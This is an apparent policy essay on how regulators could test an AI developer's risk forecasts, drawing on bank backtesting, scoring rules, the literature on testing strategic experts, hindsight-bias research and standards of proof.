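AI developers would offer similar explanations. A filter that didn't run on contractors' traffic belongs in the first class. If Arden changed its model after making the forecast, that would resemble a bank changing its positions during the day. The third class is the easiest to abuse because it combines chance with mistaken assumptions. If markets move much more than a bank's model predicted, the bank may have been unlucky, or its model may have been bad. Arden could similarly say that its customers behaved in ways it hadn't expected, which might be true but wouldn't show that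 its forecast was right.

The committee also separated errors in the bank's model from changes in what the bank was doing. It recommended comparing each limit with both the actual result and a hypothetical one, meaning what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The hypothetical result leaves out fees, which can hide a bad model by making the actual result look better. A regulator could do something similar for Arden by replaying the year's tasks with the version of the model the forecast covered.

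### The present rule

The committee has since kept the same zones and almost the same proportional penalties. The multiplier on a bank's risk measure is still a third higher after ten breaches than after none. However, the capital requirement now depends mainly on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days, while the bank-wide test still uses the 99% limit.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts a day as a breach if the bank can't produce the limit or the result, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The same principle would be useful for AI, where a month without working logs could count as a failed forecast. The bank must document and explain every breach, and the supervisor uses the higher of two breach counts, one based on actual results and the other on hypothetical results. Under the current text, the supervisor will impose a higher requirement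 in the amber zone. This seems to leave the bank less room to argue than in 1996, although the committee's guidance still encourages supervisors to hear the bank's explanation before acting.

Individual trading desks must now pass their own tests. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 breaches in a year of its 99% limit, or more than 30 of a lower limit that should hold 97.5% of the time. It must also pass a *profit and loss attribution test*, which compares two calculations of each day's hypothetical gain or loss, one from the risk model and the other from the systems the bank uses to value its positions. The desk passes comfortably if the correlation between how the two calculations rank the days is above 0.80 and the largest difference between their distributions of results is below 9 percentage points. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest difference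 is above 12 points.

This test uses the size of every day's gain or loss, so supervisors can discover that a model leaves out an important risk without waiting for large losses. An AI regulator could get similar information by comparing forecasts of frequent failures with what happens in real use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4.

A desk that fails has to use the *standardised approach*, a formula set by regulators, so the supervisor can reject the bank's model without producing a better one. Banks can also choose the formula from the start. According to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026), the Bank of Montreal and UBS did so, but believed that their regulators might still adopt softer rules like those in the United States. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expected a reform inspired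 by the American rules to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly. If firms can opt out of a demanding test, the regulator may have few forecasts to check.

The international standard also applies only where governments adopt it. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary adjustments that will apply for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the member states object. According to *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026), the Commission wanted to protect European banks from a competitive disadvantage while other large jurisdictions delayed the rules. Governments might give AI developers similar relief for the same reason.

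### What AI regulators would lack

A bank makes 250 forecasts a year and learns the result of each within a day. If Arden released three models a year and made one forecast for each, covering a year, it would need about 83 years to make 250 forecasts. By then its early results would be weak evidence about its current models.

Forecasts can still be tested when a model changes often. A bank's positions change every day, and the bank makes a new forecast each time. AI developers could likewise make a new forecast for every version of a model, as long as each version ran long enough to produce results. Bank supervisors also had to shorten the forecasts to test them. The 1996 capital requirement used a ten-day loss, but positions can change a great deal in ten days, so the test used a one-day loss.

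The rarity of serious harm is harder to deal with. The Basel test checks for losses that should occur two or three times a year. Losses that destroy a bank are much rarer, and a bank could have an excellent record on its daily limits and still badly misjudge the risk of these rarer losses.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies similar differences between AI and medicines. A drug company tests a particular molecule, and regulators usually know which side effects to look for. The trials also tend to produce enough cases of these side effects for ordinary statistical analysis. Like an AI regulator, a medicines regulator is less informed than the company, but it knows that the trials took place and sees their results on roughly the same schedule. With frontier AI, it is difficult to define the product, and some of the possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to give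 them a probability.

A regulator could still use a traffic-light test for frequent failures. Suppose Arden had to state a monthly ceiling that should hold 99% of the time for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. That would provide 240 forecasts a year, almost as many as a bank makes. The forecasts would not be independent, though, because one bad update could cause a dozen ceilings to be breached at once.

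### The incentive to state a low risk

If a regulator allows a release only when the stated risk is below a threshold, the company can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues warn, the company then has more reason to produce a low estimate. Estimates of AI risk depend so much on judgement that a company can often reach the figure it wants and still make it look plausible.

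One proposal is for regulators to verify the estimates, perhaps by making their own, or to require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. Another is to divide a risk into steps and give each assessor only one. For a biological attack, separate assessors would estimate how much AI helps with having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to adjust their estimate to produce a particular total.

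This works against an assessor who is aiming for a particular total, but not against a bias that all the assessors share. Suppose the total risk is the product of five probabilities, and each assessor states a probability that is 70% of the one he or she believes. The total is then 0.7^5, or 17%, of what it should be, so a true risk of 6% becomes 1%, even though no single assessor would seem to have understated much.

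### How much a scoring penalty deters

A regulator could try to encourage honest forecasts by charging developers according to a proper scoring rule. Suppose it charges Arden $100 million times the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome. If Arden believes the risk is 10% but states 1%, the lie raises its expected charge by only $0.81 million. The increase is $100 million times the squared difference between what Arden believes and what it states, (0.10 − 0.01)², so it is a small share of the $100 million whenever both probabilities are small. If the release threshold were 2%, Arden could state a figure just below it, and the lie would cost even less, about $0.64 million on average. A developer that believes 1% and states 0.01% loses about $9,800 on average, although it has understated the risk a hundredfold.

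The *logarithmic rule* penalises such lies more heavily. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so when an event occurs, the penalty is larger the closer its forecast probability was to zero, without limit.

| Rule and forecast | Payment after an incident | Payment after a quiet year | Average if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, Arden states 10% | $81.0m | $1.0m | $9.0m |
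| Quadratic, Arden states 1% | $98.0m | $0.01m | $9.8m |
| Logarithmic, Arden states 10% | $230.3m | $10.5m | $32.5m |
| Logarithmic, Arden states 1% | $460.5m | $1.0m | $47.0m |

With the same $100 million multiplier, the lie costs $14.4 million on average under the logarithmic rule. Part of the difference from the quadratic rule comes from the larger payments. If the regulator scaled down the logarithmic rule so that a forecast of 1% followed by an incident cost $98 million, as it does under the quadratic rule, the lie would cost about $3.1 million on average. That is nearly four times as much as under the quadratic rule, but still small compared with what a release might earn.

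Suppose avoiding a delay is worth $1 billion to Arden. To make the lie unprofitable under the quadratic rule, the regulator would need a stake of about $123 billion. Under a logarithmic rule with penalties large enough to do the same, Arden would have to pay about $32 billion after an incident if it had stated 1%, and about $16 billion if it had honestly stated 10%. The regulator could give every developer a fixed refund to offset the average cost of honest forecasting without changing the incentives, but a developer would still need enough money to pay the penalty after an incident.

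A company can't pay more than it has, and this limit can reverse the incentive to forecast honestly. If Arden could pay at most $200 million, it would pay that amount after an incident whether it had stated 10% or 1%. After a quiet year, it would pay $10.5 million if it had honestly stated 10%, but only $1 million if it had falsely stated 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, Arden would therefore save about $8.6 million on average by lying. A regulator could demand a deposit or insurance before the release, but it would have to cover the penalty Arden would owe after an incident if it had stated the lowest forecast the regulator accepted.

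### Passing a test without knowing anything

A regulator could wait for a long record and test its calibration instead of charging for individual errors. Foster and Vohra (2011) start *Calibration* with the same difficulty as Arden's case. They ask whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it then rained.

*Calibeating* measures calibration by averaging, over all days, the squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Suppose a forecaster says 10% on fifty days and it rains on five of them, and says 30% on fifty other days and it rains on twenty. The difference is zero for the first fifty days and 0.1 for the others, so the score is 0.005.

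In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get this score as close to zero as desired, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random, because any fixed rule could fail, for instance if it rained exactly when the forecast was below 50%. If the forecaster picks randomly between two neighbouring values, and the weather can't depend on that day's draw, the forecaster can make the errors cancel out over time.

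Hart (2015) outlines a short proof. Imagine a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker, who tries to make the forecasts poorly calibrated. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may use only a limited set of values, such as whole percentages. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could stay calibrated by announcing the actual probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest allowed value. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against any rainmaker strategy without knowing it.

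The same argument applies to many tests besides calibration. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test on a finite record, a completely ignorant expert can choose forecasts that are also likely to pass, whatever happens. In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, extended the result to broad classes of tests with unlimited data. Shmaya's version covers every test that uses only the forecasts the expert actually made and the outcomes that followed, which is how most people would check a forecaster. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that a test open to this kind of manipulation essentially cannot reject a strategic expert.

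Developers usually know a good deal about their models, so a regulator also has to worry that they will hide what they know. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) works out how far an informed expert can distort forecasts and still pass a calibration test. The expert can report the average of several different forecasts in place of each one, but can't change the average itself.

Suppose a developer knows that ten of its hundred models each have a 10% risk and that the others have almost none. If it reports these risks truthfully, a regulator with a 2% threshold will block the ten dangerous models. If it reports 1% for all hundred, the regulator will allow them all, and the forecasts will still be calibrated, because about one model in a hundred will cause an incident, as forecast. Under the quadratic rule with a $100 million stake, giving every model the same forecast would cost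 the developer an average of only about $90,000 per model.

### What the results assume

The results on ignorant experts assume a test that a truthful expert is likely to pass however the world works. A regulator willing to rule out some possibilities can do better. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* constructs a test that an ignorant expert can't manipulate if the expert has to treat the order of the outcomes as irrelevant. The test needs unlimited data. With a finite record, this restriction isn't enough, partly because an expert could still offer a very vague theory, such as "the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%", which is compatible with almost any finite record.

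A regulator can refuse vague forecasts and require a single failure rate for the next million conversations. If the conversations are independent, a developer can't reliably pass this test without some idea of the true rate. For example, a developer that guesses 10 failures will fail the test if there are 200.

The results also assume that the expert only wants to pass. Arden wants to pass with low forecasts, which is harder. A forecaster without knowledge has to react to what happens to stay calibrated, so its forecasts have to rise if incidents keep happening. A developer that states 1% every year when the true risk is 10% will eventually fail a calibration test. Despite the theorems, a regulator can therefore hold a bad record against a developer, but it can infer less from a good record, since a developer can pass a test without understanding its models.

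A long record may also help an ignorant developer, because each result helps it adjust its next forecast. It can look competent at forecasting frequent failures just by repeating last month's rates. For example, the old rates for GPT-5.2 did almost as well as OpenAI's simulation. A regulator should therefore check how much better a developer's forecasts are than this rule's, especially just after a new model comes out.

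In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found an exception to the negative results. Their test requires the expert to submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. A truthful expert passes, while an ignorant one will fail on infinitely many sequences, whatever random method they use to choose the theory. But the real sequence may not be one of these, and the test requires an infinite record. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that an ignorant expert can maintain a false reputation for any number of periods fixed in advance, against any test that doesn't reject the truth. A complete theory is also hard to supply, since twenty yes-or-no outcomes can occur in more than a million different sequences.

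Other researchers have stopped trying to identify the informed experts. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* notes that work on these tests rarely specifies how anyone benefits from knowing which experts are informed, and that decision theorists value information for the better decisions it allows. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) examines whether an expert will accept a contract whose payments depend on the outcome, in the hope that only informed experts will accept. This works only if a company can and will pay the penalties, so it has the same problem with bankruptcy. The paper also describes a 2007 proposal by Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya that protects a decision-maker from harmful advice without revealing whether the expert knows anything.

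A regulator could apply that idea by starting with its own rough estimate, as bank supervisors start with a standard formula. For example, it could assume a 5% risk for every new agent and accept Arden's 1% only after Arden's earlier forecasts had clearly been more accurate than its own. For serious incidents, this could take decades, and the regulator would have to rely on its own estimate in the meantime.

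### Comparing two forecasters

A regulator learns more if a second forecaster answers the same question. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts. The regulator chooses the expert who gave the higher probability to what actually happened, and doesn't need to know anything about the process that produces the outcomes.

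If Arden states 1% and an independent evaluator states 10%, the likelihood ratio is the same as before, so the comparison takes just as long. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes, on average, more than 20 yearly forecasts if the evaluator is right and at least 42 if Arden is right. A rival forecast makes it harder for an ignorant developer to pass the test, but it doesn't make serious incidents more frequent.

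The result also depends on one expert being informed. If neither is, the regulator only learns which was less wrong, or luckier. A regulator that knows little about AI can't be sure that either forecaster is informed, particularly if both rely on the same evaluations. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe how experts can also manipulate comparative tests.

### Sealed, rival and common forecasts

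A developer could *seal* its forecasts by depositing them with an independent body before the release. The deposit would fix the wording, the model version and the date. Sealing would prevent the developer from changing a forecast after an incident, and prevent rival forecasters from copying each other. If Arden had to deposit a full year of forecasts at once, it also couldn't use each month's results to adjust the next month's forecast. The body would have to open every deposit, because otherwise Arden could deposit forecasts of both 1% and 10% and later reveal only the more accurate one.

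Sealing could also reduce the incentive to understate a risk. If the body kept a forecast from the regulator until the year ended, Arden couldn't use a low number to win approval. But the regulator might then approve a release even though Arden's own sealed estimate was 10%. If the body warned the regulator about every forecast above 2%, Arden would again have a reason to state less than 2%. A regulator could base its decision on public estimates and also collect sealed estimates from members of Arden's safety team to open later. If the team had consistently given higher figures than the company, the regulator would have evidence that an accurate-looking record was partly luck.

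Rival forecasts have to come from evaluators that can form their own opinion. An evaluator that sees only documents Arden has approved may repeat Arden's estimate, and one that depends on Arden for its next contract might prefer to repeat it. It would be better for the regulator to choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers.

The regulator could also have the forecaster with the worse quadratic score pay the other the difference, multiplied by a fixed stake. If the stake was $100 million, and Arden forecast a 1% risk and the evaluator 10%, Arden would pay $17.01 million after a year with an incident and receive $0.99 million after a year without one. Arden would lose an average of $0.81 million a year if the true risk was 10%, and gain the same amount if it was 1%. Both would still do best by reporting their true estimates, because neither can affect the other's score,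 and a developer that agreed with its evaluator would pay nothing. Few evaluators could afford to lose $0.99 million in every year without an incident, so the regulator might have to cover their losses. The regulator should not simply reward whoever had the better score each year, because the 1% forecast would score better in nine years out of ten even if the true risk was 10%.

*Common questions* would prevent developers from choosing what they are tested on. Suppose Arden has five products that each have a 20% risk of a certain failure, and it states 1% for each. If it can add 1% forecasts for 95 events that will almost certainly never happen, it can expect one failure in 100 forecasts and will look perfectly calibrated. The Basel Committee avoids this by making every bank forecast the same quantity, a one-day loss limit that should hold 99% of the time. An AI regulator could write twenty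 questions with fixed definitions, measurement procedures and amounts of use, and put them to every developer each quarter. Twelve developers would produce 960 forecasts a year. If the outcomes were independent, that would be almost enough to reliably detect a twofold error in forecasts of 1%, although products that share a base model would reduce the effective number of forecasts.

A regulator that knows less than the developers may fail to ask the most important question. It could therefore require each developer to propose two questions a year about dangers it has seen in its own models. The regulator would then put those questions to all the other developers. A developer might hold back questions that would embarrass it, but its competitors would have a reason to propose them.

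## Hindsight bias and the case for ignoring outcomes

Bank supervisors can compare forecasts with outcomes because a bank makes hundreds of forecasts a year. When there is only one forecast and one incident, many decision analysts would tell a regulator to ignore the incident. They argue that bad outcomes can follow good forecasts, and that people who know an outcome overrate how foreseeable it was. On this view, a regulator should judge Arden's 1% forecast only by the evidence Arden had at the time.

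Incidents sometimes happen even when a 1% forecast was correct. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called every decision a bet and wrote that its evaluation must "depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". This is right for a bet on a fair roulette wheel, where everyone knows the odds, but in Arden's case people disagree about the odds.

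### How knowing the outcome changes estimates

The best-known evidence that people overestimate how foreseeable events were comes from three experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the main experiment, Israeli students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of them.

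English-speaking students who read only the description gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who also read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome always received a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

These increases may be reasonable because, as Fischhoff acknowledges, someone who hears that one side won could infer that it was stronger than the description suggested. He therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for it.

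The error can be large for unlikely outcomes. Students who didn't know how one patient's therapy had ended gave one possible result a 6% chance. Students who had read that this result happened, and were trying to ignore it, gave it 20%. None of the outcomes the students judged was as unlikely as Arden's incident, but a reviewer who made an error of this size could easily call a careful 1% forecast reckless.

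Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.1. The same could happen in an investigation of Arden. If its staff had listed 40 dangers before the release, the line about break-ins would look like a clear warning afterwards, and investigators might forget the other 39.

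FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, has a similar title and a nearly identical description of its result, so the two may report the same data.

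Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in many experimental and real settings. Professional training doesn't seem to remove it. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study in which judges who knew that harm had occurred thought they would have foreseen it much more clearly than uninformed judges actually did. They were also more likely to find the defendant negligent.

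### Judging decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey studied a different error, *outcome bias*, in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when they know what the odds were. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

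In one version of another of their experiments, the better decision had the worse outcome. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card was red. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but not after a red card. When the classmate lost both times, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing, although switching had been a mistake.

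Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed, a larger gap than in the original. But most participants thought the outcome should count, so part of the gap may reflect their view of what makes a decision good. Only 44 leaned towards saying it shouldn't count, and their ratings still averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. That gap is inconsistent with their stated view, but its size is uncertain because the group was so small.

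In the experiment closest to a regulator's task, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*) had 76 Stanford students listen to evidence about a drawbridge in Duluth. Ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood unless an operator was there to raise it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

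Some students heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. The others heard almost identical evidence presented as a trial after a flood in the bridge's first winter. Their instructions were to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 29 of 51 (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring the operator.

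The students decided alone and received no instructions about the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, because the fictional flood has no true probability. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, a possible "foresight bias". If so, some of the gap arose because the participants in the planning hearing were too optimistic. Arden's staff were in the same position when they made their forecast.

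### The L'Aquila earthquake

By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a laboratory technician was alarming residents with predictions of a larger one. On 31 March, members of Italy's national commission on major risks met in the city. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

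Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, gave a television interview before the meeting. He said scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were continuously releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested people could relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter, sentenced each to six years in prison and ordered them to pay €7.8 million in damages. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld these decisions a year later.

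*Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) presents the 2012 verdict as a likely case of hindsight bias, in which the court decided that the group should have known more than it could have. The later acquittals fit this explanation but don't prove it. The trial judge wrote that he had convicted the group's members for assessing the risk badly and giving the public misleading information, not for failing to predict an earthquake.

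The charge that the forecast was wrong is weak, because a forecast of "unlikely, but nobody can rule it out", like Arden's 1%, can be correct even if the event happens.

The charge of false reassurance is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. Small earthquakes release too little energy to prevent a large one, since it would take about 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. De Bernardinis's statement would therefore have been wrong even if no large earthquake had followed. There is also evidence from before the disaster that officials wanted to calm people, because the head of the department had described the coming meeting as a media operation in a recorded phone call.

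To convict De Bernardinis of manslaughter, the courts also had to find that his words had contributed to deaths. Many residents traditionally went outside after a strong tremor, and relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance. This testimony is itself open to hindsight bias, because the relatives already knew the outcome when they tried to remember the victims' decisions.

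Arden could commit the same fault with a correct forecast. Suppose it tells the regulator that the risk is 1%, but its sales staff tell customers that the model can't break into other systems, so they don't need to monitor it. The sales claim is false even if the year passes without an incident, and the regulator could act on it without showing that the 1% forecast was wrong.

### Why outcomes are still evidence

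Participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments, unlike a regulator assessing Arden, knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence when the decision-maker knew much more than the evaluator, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Frontier AI developers know much more than the regulators who assess them, and they have a motive to deceive.

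Suppose 20 out of 100 releases were poorly tested and carry a 5% risk of a serious incident, while the other 80 were well tested and carry a 1% risk. The regulator should expect 1 incident from the first group and 0.8 from the second. A release that causes an incident therefore has a 56% chance of having been poorly tested, compared with 20% for a release picked at random. This is a good reason to open an investigation. If investigators then see everything about the tests, they should ignore the incident when judging whether the testing was adequate, because it adds no further evidence. In practice, they can rarely be sure they have seen everything.

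The incident is still evidence about the risk, even if Arden did nothing wrong. Before the release, a regulator who saw a 20% chance that the true risk was 10%, and an 80% chance that it was Arden's 1%, would have put the average risk at 2.8%. The incident makes the 10% figure more likely, which raises the average to 7.4%. The regulator can reasonably use 7.4% to decide whether the model should stay on sale, but saying that Arden should have forecast it at the start would be hindsight bias, because nobody had the incident as evidence then.

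A regulator that excluded outcomes completely would have to rely on Arden's own account. If Arden left an internal estimate of 10% out of its file, the file might make 1% look reasonable every time. Three incidents in ten releases would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance if the 1% forecasts were right and the incidents independent, but the regulator would have to ignore them. Excluding outcomes is also hard to do consistently after the first release, because that release's outcome is part of the evidence available when Arden makes its second forecast.

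Hindsight bias can be a reason to compare forecasts with outcomes carefully. Fischhoff warns that people who think they knew something all along see little reason to change how they make predictions. In a related study, he had people estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, when they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. After an incident, a developer could similarly persuade itself that it had always recognised the danger, and leave its forecasting method unchanged. It could test that belief by checking what its written forecast said.

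The bias can also appear alongside real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people estimated values for a set of items and then learned facts about those items. They misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth, but also made better estimates for new items. Withholding outcomes from everyone to prevent the bias would therefore also deprive people of the chance to improve.

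### Reviews that limit the bias

Telling reviewers to beware of hindsight doesn't work well. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, about half of the students in the trial version heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other ways events could have gone. Of these, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Earlier studies had also tried rewarding people for unbiased answers and urging them to try harder, and neither worked. In a review, Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that getting people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

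According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the methods that had reduced hindsight bias made people write something down, such as reasons why a different outcome could have occurred. Before reviewers give an opinion on the forecast, a regulator could require each of them to explain in writing how Arden's year might have passed without an incident. This takes little effort, but no known method of this kind removes the bias completely.

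Hiding the outcome is more reliable, because reviewers who don't know what happened can't be influenced by it. Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors review old cases. Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias* cites a 2019 article by Edward Banham-Hall and Sian Stevens whose title states that hindsight bias "critically impacts" such reviews. A regulator could mix Arden's pre-release file with files from releases that had no incident, then ask reviewers to estimate the risk of each release and judge whether the testing was good enough.

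It is hardly possible to hide the outcome of a famous incident from reviewers. Almost all AI experts would recognise the file on the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, even with the names removed. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn the outcome. But jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial.

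Reviewers can avoid this problem by assessing every forecast at the time of release, when nobody knows the outcome. Twelve developers with three releases a year each would need 36 reviews a year. The regulator would keep the reviewers' estimates and reasons, and consult these records if an incident occurred. This would protect Arden against hindsight bias, but the reviewers might share the developer's optimism about dangers that haven't happened yet. They would also see only what the developer had disclosed, so they wouldn't discover a hidden estimate of 10%.

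After an incident, a second team that knows about it should therefore be able to demand more documents. An internal memo that estimated the risk at 10% counts against Arden even if investigators found it only because of the incident, since Arden had it before the release. But the choice of documents can also introduce hindsight bias, because people who know about a break-in will look for warnings of break-ins. In the flood experiment, an official memo described several dangers from the new bridge, including floods, car accidents and boat collisions. An extract containing only the part about floods would have made the city look much more negligent. Reviewers should see the whole document that contains a warning, and any evidence against that warning.

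Fixing the criteria before the release leaves less room for hindsight, but the criteria have to concern facts that people can check. The students in the flood experiment had a precise criterion, a 10% chance of a flood, and the bias still affected their answers because they had to estimate that chance themselves. A rule against releasing a model if its risk is above 2% would have the same weakness. A regulator could instead require 1,000 break-in attempts during testing, made with the tools that customers will have. Reviewers could check this in the logs, and the answer would be the same whether or not there had been an incident. But a checklist can't cover every danger, and a developer might do only what it requires.

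Regulators should also review releases that had no incident. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. In the example with 100 releases, a regulator that investigated only after incidents would find, on average, one of the 20 poorly tested releases. If it also examined 20 randomly chosen releases without incidents, it could expect to find about four more.

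Those reviews would also show whether a fault in Arden's testing was unusual. Suppose investigators find that Arden never tested its model with the tools customers use, and conclude that this explains why it underestimated the risk. If 15 of the 20 releases without incidents had the same gap, the gap is weak evidence that Arden was more careless than its competitors, though the whole industry may be testing too little. If only one did, the criticism of Arden is much stronger. The comparison is fair only if the reviewers search the other 20 files as thoroughly as Arden's.

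## What must be proved before a forecast is found wrong

After reviewers examine Arden's file, an authority must decide whether to make a finding against the company. "The forecast was wrong" can mean four different things, and each requires different evidence and justifies different consequences.

| Finding | Main evidence | Suitable standard | Suitable consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate should now be higher | The incident, near misses, false premises | A modest probability, such as 10% | An order to reassess, more monitoring |
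| The developer's method is miscalibrated | The results of many forecasts | A test with a fixed false-alarm rate, then the balance of probabilities | The regulator corrects the developer's figures or uses its own |
| The estimate was unreasonable at the time | What the developer knew, tested and left out before release | Balance of probabilities | A fine, compulsory testing, compensation |
| The developer didn't believe the estimate, or misled others | Internal estimates, messages, witnesses | Clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond reasonable doubt for a crime | Large fines, bans on individuals, prosecution |

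The authority can find that the estimate should now be higher without accusing anyone, and it can use everything it has learned since the release. Anthropic did this with its own estimate when it discovered the gap in its biological filters and raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

Miscalibration shows only in a long record of forecasts, so a regulator can't find it after Arden's single release. Even a clear finding wouldn't explain why the forecasts were too low. The regulator could respond to such a finding by, for example, doubling Arden's stated risks when it decides on future releases.

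To find the estimate unreasonable, the authority has to show that a competent developer in Arden's position would have tested more or stated a higher risk. To find that Arden was dishonest, the authority needs evidence about what Arden's staff believed. A company can also mislead people with a figure it believes if it leaves out a fact that would have changed how they read the figure.

### Standards of proof

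In most civil cases, whoever makes an allegation must prove it on the *balance of probabilities*, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof* gives the usual reading, which is that each element of the claim must be more than 50% probable. According to *Evidence Probability and the Burden of Proof*, American courts often require *clear and convincing evidence* for civil fraud and for proceedings, such as deportation, that could take away important rights. British courts use the balance of probabilities even for civil fraud. Criminal courts in both countries require proof *beyond reasonable doubt*.

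Courts rarely put numbers on the two stricter standards. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported asking his colleagues in a New York federal court to do so. Their answers ranged from 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Arden's incident raised one regulator's probability that Arden had understated the risk from 20% to 71%, and another's from 5% to 34%. Only the first regulator could find that Arden had understated the risk on the balance of probabilities, which requires a probability above 50%.

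A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the forecast is right, and is not one of these standards. For Arden's incident it is 0.01, which many scientists would call statistically significant. The more trusting regulator reasonably puts the chance that the forecast was wrong at 34%, but someone could easily misread the p-value as meaning that this chance is 99%.

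A significance test can also fail to reject forecasts that are probably wrong. Suppose Arden makes ten independent forecasts of 1% and has one incident. The p-value is 0.096, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But a regulator that initially saw a 50% chance that the true risks were 10% rather than 1% would now see an 81% chance, which is higher than any of Weinstein's colleagues required for clear and convincing evidence.

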